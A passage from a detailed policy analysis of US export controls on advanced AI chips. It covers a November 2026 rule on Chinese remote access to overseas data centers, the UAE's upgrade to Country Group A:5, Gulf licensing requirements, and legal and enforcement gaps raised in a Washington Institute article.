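The rule does not cover chips for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centers in Malaysia without a license for each shipment, while a Malaysian, Japanese or French competitor there needs one. BIS presumably trusts American companies more because it can inspect and punish them more easily. The exclusion also gives those companies a commercial advantage, which their competitors are likely to raise in comments on the rule.

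To qualify, companies must report to BIS every month, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster notes that the duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, so a server maker that sells to an American cloud company in Johor must file the reports even if the cloud company does nothing wrong.

The exclusion applies only to this country-based requirement. An American company that gives Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia is still subject to § 744.24. Without that second control, Chinese developers could have moved their business from Southeast Asian providers to American ones.

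The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This lets the government respond quickly if smugglers move to another country. It also means a country can go from relatively free access to a license requirement for most buyers without any other department agreeing.

The November rule also changes the requirements for other countries by repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. It deletes the unenforced worldwide license requirement and, according to Morrison Foerster, restores the earlier requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. No Gulf state is among the five, so how the rule treats each one depends largely on these groups.

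The repeal also removes entry 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule created to control model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Since BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, companies will notice little immediate difference.

### Foundries and packagers

The third part concerns companies that make chips for others. In January 2025, BIS adopted a presumption that certain advanced logic chips belong to the most tightly controlled class and are for data centers. Unless they can overcome this presumption, foundries and the companies that package and test finished chips have to treat such a chip as an advanced AI chip, even if the customer claims to be designing a phone processor.

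In an April 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption. They involve BIS-approved chip designers, BIS-approved packaging companies, and designers that qualify as "authorized" under the regulations. The November rule removes some of these options for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. The tighter limits apply to designers in places that now need a license for advanced chips, so adding the five countries also affects this part of the rule.

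The government wants more oversight of chip designers in certain countries who use foundries elsewhere to make advanced chips. These designers may pass the chips to companies that could not order them directly, as happened with the TSMC processors that reached Huawei. But the presumption also affects honest designers. A Singapore startup that designs car chips may have to seek approval from Washington or find an approved packaging company, although its product has nothing to do with AI data centers. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's changes were a surprise and will have "major implications for a broad set of industries".

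### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

BIS also warns foreign governments that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

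Import restrictions are unusual in a chip rule because the EAR governs exports, so the government would have to use another law to impose them. One candidate is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports for national security reasons. Commerce has already opened a Section 232 investigation into semiconductors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's website.

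The rule's summary does not define tolerating evasion. A government that knowingly protects a smuggling ring would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a country with a small customs service, or one where renting computing power to Chinese companies is legal. The vagueness may be deliberate, since governments may be more careful if they don't know exactly what is covered. But it also makes it hard for a cooperative government to know when it has done enough.

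### Past deployments and other disputed points

The most serious legal dispute is over BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster considers these claims contestable. If BIS decides that some of these deployments broke the law, operators and their suppliers could be held liable for sales they believed were legal.

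Much may depend on how the word "for" is read. The license requirement in BIS's May 2026 guidance covers chips "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau, and the November rule describes existing law in almost the same terms. If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 chips to fulfill a contract with Alibaba, the operator would own them, but they could fairly be described as "for" Alibaba. On that reading, the supplier needed a license all along. BIS's earlier policy statement on training AI for Chinese customers also supports this reading.

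The operator would have several good answers. The industry had relied on the 2009 letter when it built data centers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that the May guidance also allowed genuine data center operators to continue the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips if they otherwise complied with the EAR. And BIS itself says § 744.24 establishes "new restrictions", which it would have had little reason to write if every chip that a Chinese company rented had already needed a license.

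BIS therefore has a weak case against ordinary cloud providers that happened to have Chinese customers. Its case is stronger where an operator bought chips specifically for one Chinese tenant, particularly if the tenant chose the hardware, paid for it in advance or controlled the building. The 90-day period allows operators to continue a service but does not excuse them for having started it.

Companies may also dispute BIS's authority over services. Section 744.24 seems designed to address this problem, since it ties each license to an export, reexport or transfer of chips. That basis for authority is strongest for new shipments, weaker when an operator signs a new customer without moving its chips, and weakest when an operator continues an existing service.

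A court may never decide the matter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export controls from the federal law normally used to challenge agency rules, so a company would probably have to raise a constitutional objection, argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, or wait for BIS to penalize it. For most companies, the comment period is a cheaper way to seek changes.

In the meantime, BIS has posted frequently asked questions and instructions for the reports that companies must file to use the exclusion for American buyers. It warns that the instructions may change.

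## Which US chip rules apply in each Gulf state?

An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman. In the UAE, government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and eight American ones can receive the same chips without a license, but exports to other buyers there require one. The November 2026 control on data centers with large Chinese customers applies in all six countries.

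### The 2025 deals and the first licenses

When President Trump visited the region in May 2025, American technology companies announced many deals with Saudi, Emirati and Qatari partners. The US and UAE governments also agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. It included a 1 gigawatt (GW) data center, the first part of a planned 5 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In return, the UAE promised to match its spending at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

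These agreements were not export licenses. Commerce first approved large shipments in November 2025, when it authorized exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42, the UAE's state-linked AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Just Security estimates that this would fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. At that ratio, the planned cluster in Abu Dhabi would hold about 1.75 million chips, 50 times what G42 had permission to buy. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years.

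If all 35,000 chips authorized for one company were B200s, their aggregate TPP would be 1.26 billion, or 105 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Either company could then cross the threshold by renting less than 1% of its chips to a Chinese customer.

Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the sales. It reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to carry out its investment pledges. BIS does not publish export licenses, so outsiders know the conditions mainly from summaries like the one quoted here.

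There is also no public count of how many advanced chips Humain and G42 had by late 2026. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services were reportedly using them by summer 2026. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026. By then, the war with Iran had disrupted Gulf ports and almost certainly slowed construction. Dent described advanced chips as arriving in the region in November.

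### The UAE's move to Group A:5

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict exports related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles, and added it to A:5, which includes close American partners. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on July 14. Ata (2026) reported in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE was the first Arab country to get A:5 status.

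BIS gave mostly military and commercial reasons. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites the UAE's 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner and its support during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. It also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. On the risk of diversion, BIS called the UAE a "regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and noted that a BIS export control officer works there with local authorities.

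Much of the upgrade is unrelated to AI. Membership in A:5 lets exporters use a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to send certain sensitive goods without an individual license if they meet certification and record-keeping conditions. For the UAE, these goods include some military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and nuclear power. Leaving D:4 also ended restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programs.

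BIS limited STA to recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, instead of giving these benefits to the whole country as it normally would for an A:5 member. Some press coverage missed this. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widened access to license exceptions but did not remove the underlying license requirements.

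### Who in the UAE can receive chips without a license

If BIS had only changed the UAE's Country Groups, AI chips would have become license-free for nearly every buyer there. Since May 2025, the only destinations for which BIS had enforced its worldwide chip requirement against all buyers were countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5. It therefore announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE, except when the recipient and all end users are on the new list. Three kinds of recipient qualify:

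- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or the government's contractors and grantees.
- G42 and Core42, G42's cloud computing company, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The two Emirati companies have weaker rights than the American ones. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) lists the eight American companies as eligible for STA, whereas G42 and Core42 can receive only computing items. For example, Microsoft could use STA to import thermal cameras to guard a data center in Abu Dhabi, but G42 could not. BIS also extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries. For G42, it named only G42 Cloud Technology and Core42, so other companies in the group may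 not qualify.

The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS said they would have to apply to keep it if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by then, but Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define that phrase. It could mean moving a headquarters, selling a majority of the shares to Americans, or both. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Even that may not be enough to keep the approval, because a note to the list ends it automatically on April 6 unless BIS issues a further notice.

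If G42 became an American company by moving its headquarters, suppliers might also be able to use the November 2026 rule's exclusion for American buyers to equip its data centers outside the UAE, in Malaysia and the other four listed countries.

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. On August 26, the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade rules, still listed G42 and Core42 with the April expiry date.

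BIS also said it intended to "favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to the UAE that involve MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. It did not add MGX to the list, and exporters still need a license for these shipments, but they have reason to expect one.

That sentence became the most politically contentious part of the rule. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a firm affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify on the rule and its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Just Security also reports that the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump and Witkoff families before the chip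 approvals of November 2025. The order of events does not prove that the purchase influenced the approvals, but BIS did not explain why MGX deserved special treatment, so the suspicion remains largely unanswered.

### What happened to the earlier license conditions?

The policy researchers Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in Just Security that the July rule removed limits on Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE, because the government had imposed those limits through export licenses that no longer applied. They also thought the United States had gained little in return, since the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments.

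They are clearly right about new shipments to approved recipients. BIS can attach license conditions, such as a ban on Chinese tenants or a duty to report customers, only if the exporter needs a license. After July 10, a server maker could sell G42 another 100,000 chips without applying for one.

The rules are less clear for chips that G42 already had, because BIS did not mention earlier license conditions in the July rule. Section 750.7 of the EAR releases exporters and foreign recipients from license conditions once the licensed items can be exported without a license. On its face, this would have freed G42 from the conditions on its first batch too, although BIS could have preserved some obligations in a separate agreement. It is also unclear whether the old conditions would return if G42's approval expired in April 2027.

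The requirement that "all end users" be on the list probably doesn't restrict cloud customers, including Chinese ones. The EAR defines an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a developer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Abu Dhabi never receives it. A broader definition would also make the exemption nearly useless to a cloud company, because every hospital or bank that rented a chip from Core42 would need to be on the list.

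The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the upgrade on different grounds in its press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), citing the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, went further, arguing that the change would strengthen AI security and disputing commentary he considered inaccurate. The BIS officer in the UAE and the country's own export controls are relevant to chips leaving the country, but they do much less about foreign customers who rent the chips over the internet.

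Under BIS's Federal Register notice, the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744 of the EAR still apply to companies on the list. But in July, Part 744 had no specific control on renting computing power to Chinese companies. For 132 days, from July 10 to November 19, G42 could probably have rented its chips to a Chinese developer without any US license, although BIS's earlier policy statement on training AI for Chinese customers might have applied to G42's suppliers. There is no public evidence that G42 did so.

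### How much did the November rule restore?

The new end-use control restores a license requirement for large Chinese tenants, but not the other conditions that BIS could have attached to a license. Because § 744.24 is in Part 744, it applies to G42 and Core42 despite their approved status. They now need a license before giving a covered Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, even if they imported the chips during the summer.

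Below that level, the list still works as it did in July. G42 can rent 333 B200s to a Chinese developer without a license under § 744.24, or more if the customer uses them only for a commercial recommender system. A condition in an individual license could have banned these rentals entirely.

The reporting and security requirements are harder to replace. Under the 2025 licenses, Commerce required reports from the companies and could hold up the next shipment if it was dissatisfied. Under the November rule, G42 must investigate its customers' ownership, but the monthly reports cover only sales to American companies in the five listed countries. The rule also does not reimpose the security requirements on G42's buildings and networks. Leber and his coauthors worried that the July change might make it harder to protect the weights of advanced AI models from theft.

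In some ways, though, § 744.24 is stronger than the conditions it partly replaces. It applies to American cloud companies in the UAE, to chips that arrived under any authorization, and to data centers that G42 operates in other countries. It also has no expiry date. If the 2025 licenses only required G42 to report Chinese customers, not ban them, the new rule would be stricter for large tenants. Without the text of the licenses, it is impossible to say exactly how much protection the July rule removed.

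BIS also retains some leverage over G42 because the company's approval ends in April 2027. If G42 applies for a renewal, Commerce could require customer reports or a complete ban on Chinese tenants as a condition. The eight American companies face no such deadline.

### The rest of the Gulf, and the UAE after November

Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman have long been in the EAR's country group D:4, as the UAE was until July. No similar upgrade has been made public for any of these five states. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule formally restored the chip requirement for D:4 countries, so the written regulations for exports to the five now match what BIS was already enforcing.

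Their practical positions still differ. Saudi Arabia has a large approved buyer, Humain, while Qatar has deals with American companies but no publicly known chip authorization of similar size. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund has invested heavily in data infrastructure abroad. Bahrain hosts Amazon data centers, but Iranian attacks took their servers offline in March, and the servers were still down in July. Amazon's license-free status in the UAE does not extend to Bahrain, because Supplement No. 8 covers only shipments to or within the UAE.

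It is less clear whether the November rule changed the UAE's own treatment. In July, BIS named the UAE in the license requirement for less powerful AI chips. For the most powerful ones, it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it said it would keep enforcing in the UAE. It repealed that requirement in November. Restoring the requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries would not cover the UAE, which is no longer in any of those groups. Unless the amended § 742.6 also names the UAE, an Emirati company that is not on the list could buy the most powerful chips without a license but would need one for weaker chips.

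The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably did not intend such an odd result. Its summary of the November rule describes the five-country requirement as coming "in addition to the current license requirements" and announces no change for the UAE. The most natural reading is that the July arrangement continues. But the summary is not the operative text, and a supplier to an unlisted Emirati company would need to confirm this in § 742.6 before shipping. The table assumes that the requirement continues.

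| Country | Country Group for chip rules | License needed for advanced AI chips? | Large chip authorizations made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | A:5 (D:4 until July 10, 2026) | Yes, except for recipients in Supplement No. 8 | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 in 2025; no numerical limit in the July rule for listed recipients |
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 | Yes, for every buyer | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain in 2025 |
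| Qatar | D:4 | Yes, for every buyer | None known |
| Kuwait | D:4 | Yes, for every buyer | None known |
| Bahrain | D:4 | Yes, for every buyer | None known |
| Oman | D:4 | Yes, for every buyer | None known |

Leber and his coauthors expected Saudi Arabia, Israel and others to seek the same status as the UAE. If Washington agrees, Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template. The firm also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Without a general scheme, each Gulf state has to negotiate its own arrangement.

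### One order, three destinations

Suppose a data center operator orders 125 servers, containing 1,000 B200 chips with an aggregate TPP of 36 million, to serve local hospitals and banks. The server maker's obligations depend on where it sends the servers.

Until April 6, 2027, the server maker needs no license to ship to G42 in Abu Dhabi. It does need one to ship to Humain in Riyadh because Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, although it may be able to use a license that BIS has already granted. Since November 19, 2026, it has also needed a license to ship the same servers to an operator in Malaysia, which is among the five listed countries.

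Now suppose the operator has already agreed to rent 400 of the chips to a developer in Shanghai to train language models, and the server maker knows this. The developer will have access to 14.4 million TPP, so § 744.24 applies in all three places. The sale to G42 now needs a license. The sales to Humain and the Malaysian operator need approval for both the destination and the end use, which BIS could presumably consider in one application. An existing license for Humain would help only if it authorized this use, since a license covers the transaction the exporter described in its application.

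If the developer rents only 300 chips, it has access to 10.8 million TPP and § 744.24 no longer applies. The table compares these cases and adds buyers with a different legal status. "Destination" means the country triggers the license requirement, and "end use" means § 744.24 does.

| Buyer | Local customers only | Shanghai developer rents 400 chips | Shanghai developer rents 300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
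| G42, Abu Dhabi | No license until April 6, 2027 | End use | No license until April 6, 2027 |
| Emirati company not on the list, Abu Dhabi | Destination | Destination and end use | Destination |
| Humain, Riyadh | Destination | Destination and end use | Destination |
| Malaysian-owned operator, Malaysia | Destination | Destination and end use | Destination |
| American-owned operator, Malaysia | No license, but monthly reports | End use | No license, but monthly reports |

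In the 300-chip case, BIS would review the whole sale to Humain or the Malaysian operator before any chips arrived, and it could prohibit Chinese tenants as a condition of the license. Because of G42's status, BIS would have no chance to do either for a sale to G42, and it might not learn of the tenant at all.

The rule for buying the chips is much stricter, because the license requirement for sales to Chinese companies abroad has no 12 million TPP allowance. The developer's Abu Dhabi subsidiary could rent 333 B200s from G42, but it could not lawfully buy even one without a license.

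## What gaps does the Washington Institute analysis identify?

Dent argues that China could benefit from American chips in the Gulf without acquiring any, through cloud customers, intermediaries, contractors, or hardware and software connected to American systems. The November 2026 rule already requires licenses for large Chinese cloud customers, including those that rent through an intermediary, so the problem there is mostly enforcement. Smaller customers, contractors and connected equipment largely fall outside the rule.

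Dent works on US foreign and defense policy toward the Gulf states, Iraq and Syria. Her article appeared on the Washington Institute's website and in the magazine *Foreign Policy* on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Her argument is about how far Washington can rely on its partners, and it is more general than the law firms' readings of the rule.

### The argument in steps

Dent calls the rule the "most serious effort" to close the loopholes through which Chinese companies have obtained American chips and computing power. Her case that the Gulf remains exposed runs roughly as follows:

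1. Advanced American chips are arriving in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, where local companies will install them, operate them and rent them out.
2. The operators of these data centers keep extensive ties with China.
3. China could gain access to the chips' computing power through a trusted partner, with or without that partner's knowledge, and without acquiring a chip.
4. Assurances from companies and diplomats cannot show that safeguards against this work.
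5. The new rules therefore leave the Gulf exposed unless operators can verify who owns, and who stands behind, each user.

The arrival of the chips is the least disputed part, and Dent explains why more are likely to follow. Both countries want to depend less on oil, and they have empty land, cheap energy and plenty of money. She also sees a benefit for Washington, which can keep American technology at the center of the region's AI industry. The Washington Institute's *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening*, which she links to, recommends "deeper—but conditional—cooperation" with Riyadh. She is therefore arguing about the terms on which the chips go to the Gulf, not for keeping them out.

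Dent's claim about present ties to China is stronger for the two states than for G42, the UAE's main data center operator. She describes both governments as having deep relations with Beijing, and the data center operators as partners that "maintain extensive ties". But for G42 she refers only to "past links", which the company publicly renounced after the Biden administration declared it a security risk.

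The central concern is the possibility of access, which Dent presents as something that Washington "fears". The analyst Adamson reported the same worry in an interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, saying that many people in Washington see chip exports to the Gulf as a potential "backdoor to China". The two accounts are good evidence that officials hold this fear, but not that anyone has used the backdoor.

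Given this uncertainty, Dent puts the burden of proof on the operators. She gives less weight to what G42 says about its links than to whether outsiders can verify its operations, ownership and partnerships. She applies a similar test to Saudi Arabia, which wants control over every layer of its AI technology. Washington will want evidence that the kingdom can protect its data centers and cloud services from unauthorized access, and Dent thinks this gets harder to prove as Saudi Arabia keeps working with both American and Chinese technology companies.

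This standard is sensible for technology that the United States could not easily get back, but it is also demanding, because an operator that has done nothing wrong still fails if it cannot prove it. The same reasoning would apply to many countries whose companies do business with China, but Dent singles out the Gulf because of the size of its data center projects, which she says "magnifies the Nvidia problem".

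### Legal gaps and enforcement gaps

A "loophole" can be either a legal gap or an enforcement gap. In a legal gap, the conduct breaks no rule, so even perfect enforcement would not stop it, and closing the gap takes new rules or license conditions. In an enforcement gap, a rule forbids the conduct or requires a license for it, but nobody detects the violation or acts on it. Fixing that requires inspectors, information and the will to use them.

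Writers on export controls often fail to distinguish gaps in the rules from gaps in enforcement. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* describes the ban as one that "worked on paper and leaked in practice". But the officials in that story feared that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had bought the chips legally, which would mean the rules themselves had a gap. BIS interprets the rules as prohibiting any such sale, so on its reading the purchases would be a failure of enforcement.

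A *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted in Political Wire's *The Real Nvidia Scandal* (2026) calls American export control policy "riddled with loopholes" and also "hobbled by incapacity and infighting". The second is a separate criticism, of the people and agencies that carry out the policy.

When supporters of the new rule talk about loopholes, they mainly mean legal ones. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, chairman John Moolenaar praised the government for "closing dangerous export control loopholes". That is fair for large-scale renting, which was generally lawful before November and now needs a license. Moolenaar called the rule "an important step", which is close to Dent's verdict of a "major step forward but not a complete solution".

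The claim that "significant loopholes" remain in the Gulf appears in the summary line above Dent's article, and editors often write such lines. In the article itself, Dent asks whether Washington can enforce its new approach in foreign data centers. She also names kinds of access that the rule barely addresses.

### How each route compares with the rule

The comparison below is an inference from the rule and law firms' readings of it, and is not part of Dent's argument. It assumes that the Chinese company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China and that the chips are already in a Gulf data center.

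| Route | Does § 744.24 require a license? | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer above 12 million TPP | Yes, except for commercial recommender systems | Enforcement |
| Cloud customer at or below 12 million TPP | No | Legal |
| Intermediary serving a Chinese company above 12 million TPP | Yes, if the party making the transfer knows | Mostly enforcement |
| Contractor that builds, maintains or manages the data center | Not for that work alone | Mostly legal |
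| Chinese hardware or software connected to the chips | Not for the connection alone | Legal |

The rule's list of five countries omits the Gulf states. This matters mainly in the UAE, where G42 and the other approved recipients can import chips without a license, unlike buyers elsewhere in the Gulf. BIS relies heavily on the end-use control for the approved recipients.

### Cloud customers

Dent writes that Gulf data centers "will need to prevent restricted users from accessing" the power of American chips. That is stricter than the BIS rule, § 744.24, which lets operators serve Chinese customers and requires a license only above the threshold.

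Whether the allowance for small rentals is a loophole depends on the rule's purpose. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". By that standard the allowance is a loophole, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a single chip without a licensed seller can still rent several hundred. In the rule's background section, however, BIS describes a narrower aim, to control computing power at a level useful for training or running advanced models. That aim implies a threshold. The smaller rentals are a legal gap either way, but "loophole" usually suggests an oversight, and BIS would probably call them an intended allowance.

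The rule also covers fewer customers than Dent's standard would. She wants operators to verify the "ownership and the affiliations of users", but coverage under § 744.24 depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If an Emirati-owned laboratory in Abu Dhabi did joint research with a Chinese university, Dent would want its cloud provider to know about that affiliation, but the laboratory itself would not be a covered customer.

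The license requirement plainly applies to large customers. An operator would almost certainly notice a tenant using several hundred of its best chips, but BIS might well not. If a Chinese tenant arrives after the chips do, BIS depends on the operator to apply for a license, unless it learns of the tenant from a supplier, an informant or an intelligence agency. An operator's silence is an enforcement failure that stricter wording in the rule would do little to fix.

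### Intermediaries

Dent warns that restricted users might reach the chips "indirectly through the cloud or other intermediaries". The rule already covers indirect access, so Dent's concern here is mostly whether Gulf operators can comply with it.

However, the license requirement depends on the operator's knowledge, as Morrison Foerster explains. If an operator investigates a reseller thoroughly but the reseller deceives it, the operator has probably not violated § 744.24, even though a Chinese company is using the chips. The reseller might be liable under other parts of the EAR, which forbid false statements and helping others to break the rules, but American officials would have to discover the deception and then find a way to punish a foreign company.

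This case is hard to place in either category. BIS clearly meant to control the access, so the text has no obvious gap, yet the operator of the chips may have complied with it. "Loophole" is an imprecise term here, because the problem is that the operator cannot find out who its customer's customer is.

### Contractors

Dent mentions contractors only briefly, as one way Beijing could gain access. The term could cover a Chinese firm that builds a data center, installs its network, repairs its servers or manages its software. A company that pours concrete learns little about the chips, while a system administrator may be able to see what customers are running and copy their data.

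Section 744.24 depends on who receives computing power. A contractor that only maintains a cluster does not receive any in the ordinary sense, so its presence does not trigger the rule. Other parts of the EAR might apply. A supplier could need a license to give the contractor controlled technical information, and an operator would need one before handing over the chips. Neither requirement generally restricts who may work inside a data center.

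Dent is also concerned about access that a partner does not know about, such as when a contractor abuses its position. The partner has not knowingly provided computing power to anyone, so there may be no transaction for which it should have sought a license. Unauthorized use of a computer may be a crime in the country concerned, but that is a matter for local police, not BIS's licensing officers. This gap is largely legal and follows from the rule's design, because license requirements make companies ask permission for things they know they are doing.

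BIS can partly fill the gap through individual licenses. For example, it could bar Chinese contractors from Humain's servers as a condition of the next shipment, and it may have done so already. It cannot set such conditions on new shipments to G42 until at least April 2027. The contractor gap is therefore wider in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia, even though Washington has given the UAE the higher status.

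BIS's authority over services is doubtful, which would be a problem for a general rule about contractors, and the bill before Congress might not resolve this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the bill as covering certain foreign remote access to computing power hosted in the United States and leading to stricter checks on customers' identities. On that description, the bill would not obviously apply to a maintenance firm working in Riyadh.

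### Connected hardware and software

Dent's remaining concern is that China could gain access through hardware or software "that may be connected to U.S. systems or chips". This phrase covers several problems, some more serious than others.

Network equipment is the most straightforward gap. Data reaches a rented chip through switches, routers and telecom lines, and a manufacturer or intruder who controls one of these might be able to intercept the data or get into the systems behind it. Encryption and careful separation of networks reduce the risk. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have set up data centers and supplied telecom networks across Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, and that this infrastructure was still operating in June. This does not mean that it is connected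 to the new American chips.

Management software raises similar issues because it needs extensive privileges to assign jobs to chips or update their settings. A Chinese supplier of such software could have as much access as an on-site administrator.

AI models are a weaker example of what Dent has in mind. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university built on Alibaba's open-source Qwen model in partnership with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras. The project combines Chinese software with American partners, but anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines, which gives Alibaba neither computing power nor, in itself, a view of the user's data. The model could contain hidden flaws, and reliance on it could increase China's influence, but those are separate concerns from access to chips.

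None of these connections triggers § 744.24 on its own. A Gulf operator could install Chinese switches next to its American servers without needing a license under this section, as long as it did not supply a covered company with computing power above the threshold. This is a legal gap because the rule sets no security standard for the building where the chips are used. As with contractors, Commerce could set such a standard through a license where a license is required.

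Intrusion also has different consequences from renting. An intruder who enters through a compromised switch is more likely to steal data or a finished model than to train a new one, because a large training run would occupy hundreds of chips for months and their owner would probably notice. BIS designed § 744.24 to limit the supply of computing power, so it unsurprisingly doesn't cover theft.

### Who stands behind each user?

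These routes share a verification problem. Dent argues that Washington needs to know both whether a Chinese company can rent computing power from a Gulf partner and whether that partner can establish who owns its users and who they are affiliated with. More broadly, she calls for oversight of the "people and systems" that can use the chips' power.

The rule's due diligence requirement partly addresses this. An operator that skips the check already violates the rule, so the gap in that case is enforcement. But Dent wants outsiders to be able to confirm the results, and BIS leaves the checking largely to companies that earn money from the customers they check.

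BIS had used a similar approach in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). A qualified outside laboratory had to review every shipment before it left the United States, but BIS left the screening of users to the company receiving the chips. That company had to apply "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures, the kind of identity checks that banks carry out, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

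Even an honest operator may be unable to determine who owns a customer. After two years of American investigation, nobody has publicly established whether Megaspeed's ultimate parent is Chinese. A compliance department in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi has fewer powers than the Justice Department and would have to decide in weeks. Refusing every customer whose ownership remains unclear would be the safest policy for Washington, but the operator would lose business, including from some legitimate companies.

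### The test for Gulf governments

Dent calls the Gulf a "litmus test" of whether Washington can enforce its new approach in other countries' data centers. Washington can pressure governments mainly through the rule's threat against countries that "tolerate evasion". The UAE has more to lose from a downgrade than Saudi Arabia because it is newly in Group A:5.

The threat is most useful against enforcement gaps. A government that ignores a large unlicensed Chinese tenant might be tolerating evasion, but § 744.24 does not restrict small rentals or the use of Chinese maintenance firms, so Washington would have to object to those through diplomacy or license conditions.

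The US government might also hesitate to punish the UAE for a clear violation. Freifeld reported in July that the UAE was playing a growing part in American strategy toward Iran and that looser controls would bring American technology companies more revenue.

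## What evidence is there of Chinese access through the Gulf?

No publicly known court case, BIS enforcement action or investigative report shows advanced AI chips, or large amounts of their computing power, reaching Chinese users through a Gulf state. There is good evidence that Gulf companies do business with Chinese ones, and weaker evidence suggests that the UAE's G42 passed other sensitive technology to China before it announced a break with Chinese suppliers in 2023. The table sorts the evidence from the strongest kind to the weakest.

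| Kind of evidence | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Documented transfer of chips or computing power | None public, though one unnamed source alleges chip smuggling | None public |
| Documented business ties | Huawei supplied G42's data centers, and G42 invested in ByteDance | Deals with the cloud businesses of ByteDance and Tencent |
| Intelligence warnings reported in the press | G42 technology allegedly reached Huawei and China's military | None known about Humain |
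| Opportunity | G42 can import chips without a license and rent them out | American chips and Chinese cloud companies are in the same market |

### The one allegation of smuggling

The only direct allegation dates from January 2025, when US officials were looking into how the Chinese developer DeepSeek got its chips. A person familiar with the matter said organized smuggling of AI chips to China had been tracked out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, according to The Star's *US probing whether DeepSeek got Nvidia AI chips through Singapore, other countries* (2025).

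Later events suggest that this source was well informed about Singapore and Malaysia. In March 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to China. Its government said servers shipped from the United States to Singapore had gone on to Malaysia, and that it did not know their final destination (Fortune (2025)). But no comparable case has become public in the UAE in almost two years.

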